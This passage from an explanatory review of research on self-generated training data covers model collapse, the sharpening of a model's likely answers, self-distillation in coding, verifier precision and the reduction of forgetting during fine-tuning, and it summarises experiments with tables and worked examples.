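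Their experiments used language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. In each round they pretrained a new model from scratch, sampled a dataset as large as the original from it, and either replaced the old data with the new dataset or combined the two. Replacement raised the error on held-out stories for every model, at sampling temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. Accumulation left the error equal or lower. To check whether the amount of data explained the result, they also trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, but more slowly, as the second row of the table shows.

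GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models. A fixed reference protected the later models, regardless of who had written it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks of models that learn from each other. In its analysis, a model collapses if data can reach it, directly or through others, from models that lack a stable source, but training only on synthetic data from a stable model does not cause collapse.

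Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a kind of image generator, on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not halt it, and the generated faces lost minor features such as glasses. Alemohammad and colleagues found that a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline of their face generator, while enough fresh real images prevented it. The resampling model predicts almost no loss in that fixed-data case (the last row of the table), so sampling noise alone cannot explain the decline. The networks' own errors, such as the cross-hatching, are a more likely cause. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises work by Bertrand and colleagues, who found that a loop with fixed real data need not collapse if the synthetic share is low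 enough.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsing only if its error grows without limit, while Alemohammad and colleagues apply their term whenever the distance from the real data keeps growing. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes damage that levels off from no damage, and places accumulation in the first group. *Position* (2025), a paper on the definitions of model collapse, observes that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher but not another, and recommends separately reporting each way a model gets worse.

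### Where real networks depart from the resampling model

The resampling model treats each question separately and memorises the answers it draws, so with one answer per question (N = 1), all variety would vanish in a single round. Language models don't behave this way. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model on one sampled solution per programming problem, it could still write different solutions. In the run by Sumit and colleagues with one pass over each answer and no truncation, entropy stayed flat through five rounds.

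The prediction fails for networks because fine-tuning makes small changes to weights that all questions share. An answer that happens to be missing from one question's samples keeps some probability, partly because the model has learned similar answers elsewhere. The relevant sample size is therefore closer to the size of the whole dataset than to the number of samples per question, although nobody has a formula that converts one into the other. Shared weights also allow a mistake learned from one question to spread to many others. This cannot happen in the resampling model, which can only repeat answers that were there at the start.

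Fine-tuning setups can also differ in which weights each round starts from. Even if developers replace all the data with new samples, they may start each round from the original base model, whose weights retain what it learned in pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues expected a pretrained starting point to limit the change, and found that it did not prevent degradation.

It is uncertain how quickly language models narrow in practice, partly because of a flaw that Liu and Han (2026) traced to the random numbers used in sampling in *Break Step*. They used vLLM, a common program for running language models, which at each step assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed fixes these numbers. If a researcher uses the same seed for every prompt in a batch, the same tokens get low random numbers at the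 same positions in every response, so they are more likely to be picked. Training then makes those tokens more probable, and reusing the seed in the next round favours them again.

Liu and Han repeatedly fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own continuations, restarting from the base weights each time, and measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. With one seed for every prompt and every round, this fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. With a new seed each round, shared by all prompts, it ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for each prompt it stayed above 0.99. Across seven models from five families, the fraction fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with the reused seed but stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds.

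Liu and Han found signs of this flaw in the released data of one peer-reviewed study of collapse in Gemma-2-27B, where three quarters of the rows from one round repeated nearly as often as they would with a shared seed. The flaw cannot explain the decline that Shumailov and colleagues observed, because they generated their data with beam search, which involves no random draws.

With independent seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, consistent with the theory of accumulating errors. The other three, Granite-3.3-2B and two Qwen models, became incoherent within three rounds. Almost all of their four-word sequences were still unique, because a count of unique phrases does not measure quality.

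### What changes in the language

A model's language can also change without becoming uniformly simpler. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of English in five small models (124 million to 2.8 billion parameters) over eleven generations. In each generation, each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, then trained on them for one epoch with no human text added.

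In GPT-2, the smallest of the five, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent, and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. But general measures of complexity rose. Words got longer, sentences' grammatical trees grew 45% deeper, and texts repeated fewer words. The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13. Judged only by complexity and perplexity, GPT-2's writing would have seemed richer and more fluent.

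Liu proposes that features decline faster if they have greater structural depth, meaning that they require more nested grammatical relations. A connective scores 0 because a writer can insert it almost anywhere, while a subjunctive scores 3. Across all five models, the rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for a feature's original frequency. This is evidence against the simplest version of the resampling account, in which features disappear because they are rare. When Liu fine-tuned on a matched set of human text instead, the correlation with depth was close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to produce the pattern.

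The declines were less consistent than the correlation suggests. In Pythia-1.4B, passives fell by half but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, the deeper features barely changed on average while the shallowest more than quadrupled. Across models, shallow features became more common relative to deep ones, but deep syntax disappeared outright mainly in GPT-2. The depth scores are also debatable. Liu gives regular past-tense verbs a depth of 1 and irregular ones a depth of 2, arguing that irregular verbs cluster in embedded clauses, but "went" needs no more grammar than "walked". The overall correlation remains significant if both get a score of 1.

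In GPT-2, regular past-tense verbs rose by 80% and irregular ones fell by 52%. The theory of iterated learning suggests a different explanation, which is that language drifts towards forms that are easy to learn when each learner learns from the previous one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations. In every generation they fine-tuned the original base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Word forms became more regular in English, German and Turkish, and rarer variants disappeared first.

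Guo and colleagues' most distinctive result concerns compositionality, which they measured by how closely similarity in sentence structure tracks similarity in meaning. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a study that stopped after three generations would have reported an improvement. The early rise could mean that the first generations clean up noisy text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was perfectly regular from the start. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The rise is weak evidence against the noise explanation, but the later fall is clear in both experiments.

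Keeping the 70% of passages rated best by a larger model sustained compositionality, but keeping a random 70% did not. However, in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) found that code models fell below their starting performance under every filter tested.

### Groups of models and the loss of rare categories

In practice, later models learn from a mixture of text written by many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models over ten rounds. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, then divided it equally among them again. They judged each group by its models' average perplexity on real articles.

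A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but the best group size kept rising with the number of rounds. Larger models and datasets made collapse worse in the less diverse groups. Adding 10% fresh human text or changing the temperature also helped, but less than adding models did.

Hodel and West attribute the benefit to different models correcting one another's errors. Random sampling cannot be the reason, since they too used beam search. Part of the benefit may come from training each model less, because a model in a group of 16 is trained on a sixteenth of the data in each round and so takes far fewer training steps. Average perplexity also does not show whether the group as a whole retains more varied knowledge.

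All of these experiments have to run the whole chain of models to measure what it loses. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, instead use separate single rounds of training to forecast the loss. Like the resampling model, their method treats the number of rare examples in each round as random, but it doesn't assume that models memorise their data perfectly. They train many models for one round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model then generates rare examples. They then chain these measurements to estimate the probability that, after six rounds, the model produces typical rare examples at less than half their original rate.

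The forecasts differed from the results of full chains by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten small models that generate points on a plane. The tenth model kept drifting away from the behaviour measured in its first round, and its forecasts were off by an average of 16 points. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models.

The same experiments show that counting the images in each category can miss a loss within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan trained image generators on pictures of clothing and accessories in which bags were the rare category, and added random disturbances to some of the synthetic images before each new round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had altered images of other items enough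 for the classifier to label them as bags, which kept the count up as recognisable bags disappeared.

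## The view that self-generated data brings out ability the model already has

A model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten already has some of the ability it needs. Training that raised this to nine out of ten would be useful even if the model learned nothing new. Huang and colleagues give the main theoretical account of this effect, which they call sharpening. A model trained only on its own output, without outside feedback, cannot gain new information, so they argue that any improvement must come from making good answers easier for the model to produce.

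### How sharpening works

Computing the likelihood of a given response is quick because it takes only one pass of the model over the text, but finding the likeliest response is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. If likely responses also tend to be correct, a model may contain good answers that ordinary sampling seldom produces.

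Huang and colleagues score each response with a self-reward, which is its log-probability under the base model:

r(y | x) = log p(y | x)

Training maximises the average self-reward minus β × KL(trained‖base), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. The solution multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

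p(y | x) × exp(log p(y | x) / β) = p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 the exponent is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Accuracy rises from 50% to 66% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 24% if the second is. In the second case, accuracy falls to 7% at β = 0.25, where the exponent is 5.

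Average accuracy can rise even if sharpening hurts on most questions. Suppose every question in a set has these same probabilities, and the correct answer is always the first or the second. Squaring then raises average accuracy as long as the first answer is correct on more than about 29% of the questions.

Sharpening whole responses is different from lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's responses start with token A and are divided equally among ten continuations. The other 40% start with B, and nine tenths of those continue in the same way. The most likely response then starts with B and has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.06 for each response that starts with A. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises B's share from 40% to 78%, whereas a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 31%.

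Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, would also choose A. Huang and colleagues prove that it finds the most likely response once that response has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half. Training therefore only needs to raise the response's probability above that threshold for greedy decoding to find it.

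### Best-of-N fine-tuning and coverage

To sharpen a model in practice, Huang and colleagues sample N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest likelihood, and fine-tune on it. With the three answers above and N = 5, this selects the top answer whenever it appears among the five samples, so the top answer makes up 97% of the training data.

The method needs the likeliest response to turn up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient:

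C = the average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

where y* is the likeliest response to prompt x. To sharpen the model on all but a fraction ε of prompts, they set N in proportion to C/ε. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and scores them needs a total number of samples at least proportional to C. If y* has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501, almost entirely because of the second half. Long responses are a particular problem, since a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a probability of only about 1 in 28,500. A relaxed version of the theory accepts responses that are close to the likeliest.

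Huang and colleagues first tested whether likelier responses are better. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the likeliest. This method beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some of them. Llama-3.2-3B was sometimes too weak for its likelihoods to be a useful guide. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, selecting by likelihood favoured short responses that left out the reasoning. Majority voting and selecting by average likelihood per token generally worked better than selecting by total likelihood.

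They then fine-tuned on the selected responses for four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. The relative increases in accuracy over greedy decoding from the base model were 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% for the same model on a test of logical reasoning, 2% for it on school mathematics, and 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. Because they picked cases where selection already worked and reported the best checkpoint from each run, the results are better evidence that sharpening can work than that it usually does.

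### Simple self-distillation

The strongest evidence that a model can improve without any check on its answers comes from programming. In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used a method they call simple self-distillation. Training Qwen3-30B-Instruct on one of its own unchecked solutions to each of about 10,000 problems raised its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6 from 42.4% to 55.3%. The gain was 6.5 percentage points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones. With five attempts per problem, its success rate on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

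All six models that they tested improved:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
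| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

The benchmark has only 131 problems, so gains of two or three points could be noise. The result for Qwen3-30B-Instruct is much more reliable, since its pass@1 also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an earlier set of 374 problems. The GPT-OSS figures must contain an error, because the reported overall gain of 5.3 points is larger than the gain at any difficulty level (3.3 points on easy problems, −0.8 on medium and 1.7 on hard). Judging by the share of problems at each level, the model's starting score was probably about 73%, which would make the overall gain little more than one point.

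For the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1. If training had only made each model's most likely solution more likely, extra attempts should have become less useful.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program, locks and forks. At a lock, only one token makes sense, such as the value that has to follow "if n ==". At a fork, several tokens are reasonable. A function might begin with a loop or a recursive call, for example, and each leads to a different solution. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but makes the model choose the same option too often at forks. A high temperature adds variety at forks but causes mistakes at locks.

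The training data for Qwen3-30B-Instruct was generated by raising the temperature to 1.6, keeping at most the top 20 tokens, and then applying a top-p of 0.8. The table shows how such settings change the token probabilities at an invented lock and fork, each with five possible tokens.

| Sampling | Lock | Fork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model at temperature 1 | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 |
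| Temperature 0.5 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.31, 0.14, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Temperature 1.6 | 0.81, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.28, 0.21, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Temperature 1.6, then top-p of 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.26, 0, 0 |

With both adjustments, only the correct token remains at the lock, while three options remain at the fork and their probabilities become more even. The third option is more common in the training data than in the base model's ordinary output. The training data are therefore not just the model's most likely responses, and simple self-distillation is not sharpening in Huang and colleagues' strict sense.

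The same settings do not always protect the top token at a lock. If its probability starts at 0.90 and the others are at 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the settings keep two tokens and reduce the top one to 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues built a small simulation in which every successful path goes through one fork and three locks. The base model succeeded 8.3% of the time at its best single temperature. After self-distillation, its best success rate was 13.8%, at a temperature about three times as high. They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. After training, its top few tokens held more of the probability, but raising the temperature also let more alternatives through than before.

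### Whether better sampling could do the same

If self-distillation mostly reshapes token probabilities, better sampling settings might achieve the same result without training. Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the base Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model scored 11.8 points higher than the best of these runs.

They explain the gap with a proof about the limits of sampling settings. Applying temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order, always keeps some number of the model's top-ranked tokens and multiplies the differences between their log-probabilities by a single factor. These settings therefore cannot move a good token above a bad one, or make the options at forks more equally likely without letting in more wrong tokens at locks. Training can do both because it changes the model's own probabilities.

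This explanation is incomplete because the proof and the comparison cover only a single pass of temperature and truncation. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would have, at each step, the base model's probabilities after one such pass. Sampling from it with new settings would add a second pass, and software could apply both passes to the base model without any training.

In the stress test described earlier, most of the solutions the model wrote at temperature 2 without truncation contained no usable code, yet training on all of them still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. (These are the best scores among many checkpoints and temperatures, but several neighbouring settings came within a point or two.) The gain therefore probably did not come mainly from correct solutions. But without truncation, exact imitation would only have changed the model's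 temperature, and the base model scored no higher than 43.5% at any temperature tested. Unless the best temperature lay outside the tested range, some of the gain must come from how the network generalises from its samples, which a theory of single steps does not describe.

### Whether a model can improve without an outside check

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, found no improvement from a simpler form of self-training. They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, taken from the end of the main stage of pretraining. Each model wrote a billion tokens of general text, starting from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a pretraining document. They then continued pretraining each model on its own text and repeated the cycle twice more. The average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell from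 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one.

They also tested whether it helps to favour text to which the model assigns high probability, meaning text with low perplexity. The smaller model generated three times as much text as it needed for training. When they trained it on the third with the lowest perplexity, it scored 59.8 after one round, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 before training. Filtering prevented most of the loss but produced no gain.

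A control run used a billion tokens of curated real text to check whether the training procedure was at fault. Real text improved only the smaller model, to 60.6, while the larger one stayed at 65.3. The control therefore shows that self-generated text was worse than real text, but not that real text helps the larger model.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Simple self-distillation fits this description only loosely. People wrote the programming problems and chose the sampling settings, but the training included no information about which solutions were correct.

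Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can check its own solutions. Qwen3-4B wrote up to eight solutions to each question in large sets of mathematics, science and programming questions, with no answer key. It then judged each solution in three stages. First it guessed the question from the solution and checked whether the guess matched the real question. Next it checked the solution's facts and logic, and finally it judged whether the answer was correct. In the strictest setting, a solution had to pass each stage five times out of five.

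When Lee and Liang trained a model on unchecked programming solutions, its scores on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6 fell. Training on solutions that had passed the strictest self-check raised its score from 45.1% to 49.0% on v5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on v6. In mathematics, its score rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three problems.

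The three-stage self-check led to an average gain of 8.4 points on the two mathematics competitions, compared with 4.9 when the model was simply asked, also five times, whether each solution was correct. A strict check needed plenty of solutions to choose from, because otherwise it left too little training data. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved on average in all three subjects, though by less in mathematics and science than the 4-billion-parameter model.

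Lee and Liang's comparison with checking at test time supports the idea that the model already had the ability. When the original Qwen3-4B wrote up to eight solutions to a new problem and checked them in the same way, using up to 168 calls to the model, it scored 68.0% on the AIME and 45.3% on HMMT. These scores were close to what the trained model achieved with a single call.

### When a self-check stops working

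Self-checking can stop being useful as training continues. A check that accepts response y with probability a(y) changes the model's distribution from p(y) to one proportional to p(y) × a(y). If the check accepts all the model's responses equally often, a(y) is constant and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, so the result is the same as training without a check.

Song and colleagues prove this for models that review their own code, and observed it in a small code model over repeated rounds. The model gave its own programs increasingly high acceptance scores while its benchmark results fell. Independent checks, such as whether the code compiled, kept more of the code executable but did not stop the decline in correctness, since a program can compile and still solve the wrong problem.

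Theoretical results also support self-checking. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds without enough real data, but that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions, even if all the data are synthetic. This is compatible with the proof by Song and colleagues, because a confidence filter helps only while confidence still separates good responses from bad ones. The result is also weaker than a proof of improvement, since a model can remain stable without getting better.

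Unlike sharpening, an outside check can favour an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, as the answer key did in the earlier three-answer example. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) argues that an outside verifier, whether a person or a better model, adds information that can turn collapse into improvement. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse in two practical tasks, calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. The theory is still developing, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies linear regression while varying how strict the check is relative to the model's initial error.

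### How accurate the check must be

A verifier's precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in two programming tasks.

In the first task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote complete video games from short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 111 existing games, had it write new ones, and kept those that launched without errors. They then retrained from the original weights on the existing games plus the accepted ones. After three rounds, the share of its games that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on 25 tasks from genres absent from the training data. With 32 attempts per task, the share of tasks with at least one successful launch rose from 84% to 100%. The model could already produce a game that launched for most tasks, but it rarely did so in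 one attempt.

The gain disappeared with a weaker check that only opened and closed each project. It accepted 887 of the initial model's 888 games, but only 73 of those passed the strict test. After one round of training on the same number of accepted games, the clean-launch rate was 8.6% with the weak check and 13.6% with the strict one. Adding duplicates of the existing games instead reduced the rate to 5.6%, so the benefit did not come from extra training data alone.

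The second task used introductory programming problems with unit tests, so Zhou and colleagues could control precision directly. They trained a Qwen3-4B model on sets of 1,300 generated solutions to the same problems, varying the share that were correct. The gains are in percentage points, from a starting pass@1 of 20.4%.

| Share of solutions that were correct | Gain in pass@1 | Gain if strictly proportional |
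| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to precision. In a separate comparison, though, training on incorrect solutions that passed at least half the tests raised pass@1 by 2.11 points, while training on a broader set of incorrect solutions, which only had to be valid code, lowered it by 0.10 points.

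In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, accepting incorrect solutions did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct training solutions with incorrect ones reduced pass@1 by 1.58 points, while having the verifier reject three quarters of the correct solutions reduced it by only 0.03 points. The number of training solutions for each problem was kept the same in this comparison, so the rejected solutions had close substitutes. A verifier that rejected every correct solution to the harder problems would do more damage.

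Generating four times as many solutions added 1.62 points with the strict check, but only a statistically insignificant 0.31 with a check that accepted partly correct programs. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore have gained more from making the check stricter than from generating more solutions.

The harm done by each of the two mistakes appears to change in reinforcement learning, where training penalises a rejected response instead of leaving it out. Under GRPO, wrongly rejecting a quarter of the correct responses lowered the model's success rate on its training problems from 0.70 to 0.61. On new problems, wrong rejections also seemed to do more harm than wrong acceptances, but the difference was within the margin of error.

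### Differences that could explain the conflict

The studies differ in what the models wrote, how the researchers sampled it and what they measured.

| Study | Self-generated text | Check | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | One solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems | None | Better at programming |
| Nakamura and colleagues | A billion tokens of general text per round | None, or perplexity | No gain on general benchmarks |
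| Lee and Liang | Up to eight solutions to each question | None | Worse at programming |
| Lee and Liang | Up to eight solutions to each question | The model's own judgement | Better at mathematics, science and programming |
| Song and colleagues | 5,000 selected programs per round | None, compilation and quality rules, or the model's own scores | Worse at programming |
| Zhou and colleagues | Eight or more programs per task | Launching cleanly, or passing all unit tests | Better at programming |

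The results of Nakamura and colleagues are the easiest to reconcile with the others. Making a model commit to its better answers can raise its score on programming problems, but a continuation of a web page usually has no correct answer, and a model cannot learn new facts from text it wrote. Zhang and colleagues did not find an increase in general knowledge either, as their two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within 0.3 points of their earlier scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues also trained their smaller model more intensively, with a peak learning rate 12 times the one Zhang and colleagues used.

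Zhou and colleagues succeeded over several rounds where Song and colleagues did not, probably because Zhou's team tested whether programs worked and also trained on human-approved examples in every round. Checking only that programs compile and meet quality rules lets many incorrect ones through, and the results on precision suggest that these incorrect programs contribute little.

The conflict between the results of Zhang and colleagues and those of Lee and Liang is harder to explain. Both teams fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on unchecked solutions to roughly 10,000 programming problems and tested them on LiveCodeBench, but Zhang and colleagues saw an improvement and Lee and Liang saw a decline. The most obvious difference is sampling. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6 and a top-p of 0.8 for their 4-billion-parameter instruct model. Lee and Liang used 0.8 and 0.95,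 which makes the options at forks less even and removes less of the tail. But temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a top-p of 0.8, and its score still rose by 3.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each trained model with different sampling settings from those they used for its base model. Their temperature sweep suggests that this difference explains little of the gain in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, but it could matter more where the gain is small. The two teams also started from different versions of Qwen3-4B. Neither team ran a direct test, which would train the same version separately on checked and unchecked solutions, sampling each kind with both teams' settings.

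## The view that familiar responses protect what the model already knows

Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, but model-written answers tend to do less of this damage than human-written ones. One explanation is that model-written answers contain fewer tokens that were improbable under the base model. On this view, human-written text would be just as safe if it were equally probable under that model.

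### Why surprising tokens have large effects

The SFT loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.105 for a token with probability 0.9 and 4.61 for one with probability 0.01, about 44 times as much. The effect on the model differs less. As in the three-answer example, training pushes the target token's logit up by 1 − p and each other token's logit down by that token's probability. The sizes of these pushes add up to 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 at p = 0.9 and 1.98 at p = 0.01, about 10 times as much.

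A surprising token with probability 0.01 therefore pushes the model about ten times as hard as a familiar one with probability 0.9. In a text with 24 of these surprising tokens and 76 familiar ones, the surprising tokens supply about three quarters of the total push. They also keep pushing for longer, because the model needs many updates before it assigns them high probability.

These updates change weights that the model also uses for all its other tasks. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Training has to make "ball" less likely there, and may also make it less likely where it is the right word.

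These pushes cancel on average when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, but they add up when it trains on human text in an unfamiliar style, because the same surprises keep recurring in that text.

### Early evidence from rewritten answers

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions written by humans, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The AI-written solutions were much more predictable to both models than the human ones. Mistral scored 20.6% on algebra after training on human algebra solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. The difference was larger on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where Mistral's score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% with the human algebra solutions but rose to 55.3% with GPT-4's. Llama showed no such benefit on GSM8K, scoring 36.0% with the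 human algebra solutions and 35.0% with GPT-4's.

GPT-4's solutions were also longer and more detailed. To test whether detail explained the result, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write even more detailed step-by-step solutions, but Mistral scored only 23.9% on algebra after training on them. They also had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity. Training on the lower-perplexity version gave a better score on the trained task in all 12 comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on GPT-4 answers with an average perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on paraphrases with a perplexity of 4.7. Clumsy paraphrasing may explain some of the gap.

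A further experiment suggests that familiarity has diminishing returns. GPT-4 corrected the errors in Mistral's answers with as few changes as possible. The corrected text had an average perplexity of 2.5, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4's own answers. Training on the corrected text gave better results on two tasks, worse on two and the same on one.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained rewrite the answers itself. They gave Llama-2-7B each question with its reference answer as a guide and had it write its own response. If the final answer to a mathematics problem no longer matched the reference, they kept the original text. They then trained the model on the rewritten answers without showing it the references.

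Training on the original answers to a set of tool-use problems raised the model's tool-use score from 19.6% to 34.8%, but lowered its GSM8K score from 29.4% to 21.5% and its HumanEval coding score from 13.4% to 9.8%. Training on rewritten answers raised the tool-use score to 36.6% and the HumanEval score to 15.2%, and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged at 29.1%. Rewriting also preserved more of the model's refusals of harmful requests. But the protection was sometimes weak. After training on programming problems, the tool-use score fell from 19.6% to 3.6% with the original answers and to 8.0% with the rewritten ones.

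When Yang and colleagues mixed original and rewritten answers, a larger share of rewritten answers led to smaller weight changes and less forgetting. But rewriting changes both the source of the text and how familiar it is to the model, so this experiment cannot show which of the two reduces forgetting.

### Masking surprising tokens in human text

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, separated the two by making human text more familiar without rewriting it. Their main models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model on either 374 Python problems from the MBPP dataset or competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then tested it on whichever of the two it had not been fine-tuned on, as well as on GSM8K, science questions and database queries.

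The researchers compared four kinds of training text, including the original human solutions and the model's own rewrites of them. For a third kind, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the correct one with the lowest perplexity. On the Python problems, Llama's average perplexity was 4.83 for the human solutions, 1.69 for the rewrites and 1.16 for the self-generated solutions.

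The fourth was the human text with selective token masking. The researchers ran the base model once over each human solution and recorded each token's perplexity, which is the inverse of its probability. They then excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, or a probability below 0.4. These tokens, 20% to 24% of the total, remained as context for later ones, but the model was not trained to predict them.

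The table shows the average change in score on tasks the model was not trained on, as a percentage of the starting score. A fall from 50% to 40%, for example, counts as −20%.

| Model | Trained on | Human text | Rewritten | Self-generated | Masked human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Python | −38.2% | −3.2% | −8.1% | +0.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MATH | −36.7% | −14.1% | −1.7% | −2.9% |
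| Llama 3 8B | Python | −34.7% | −5.3% | +3.1% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | −14.1% | −1.1% | +0.3% | −0.3% |

Masking protected the models about as well as self-generated text did. On the trained task, ordinary human text made the models 2% to 23% worse, whereas masking left one result unchanged and improved the other three by 3% to 8%.

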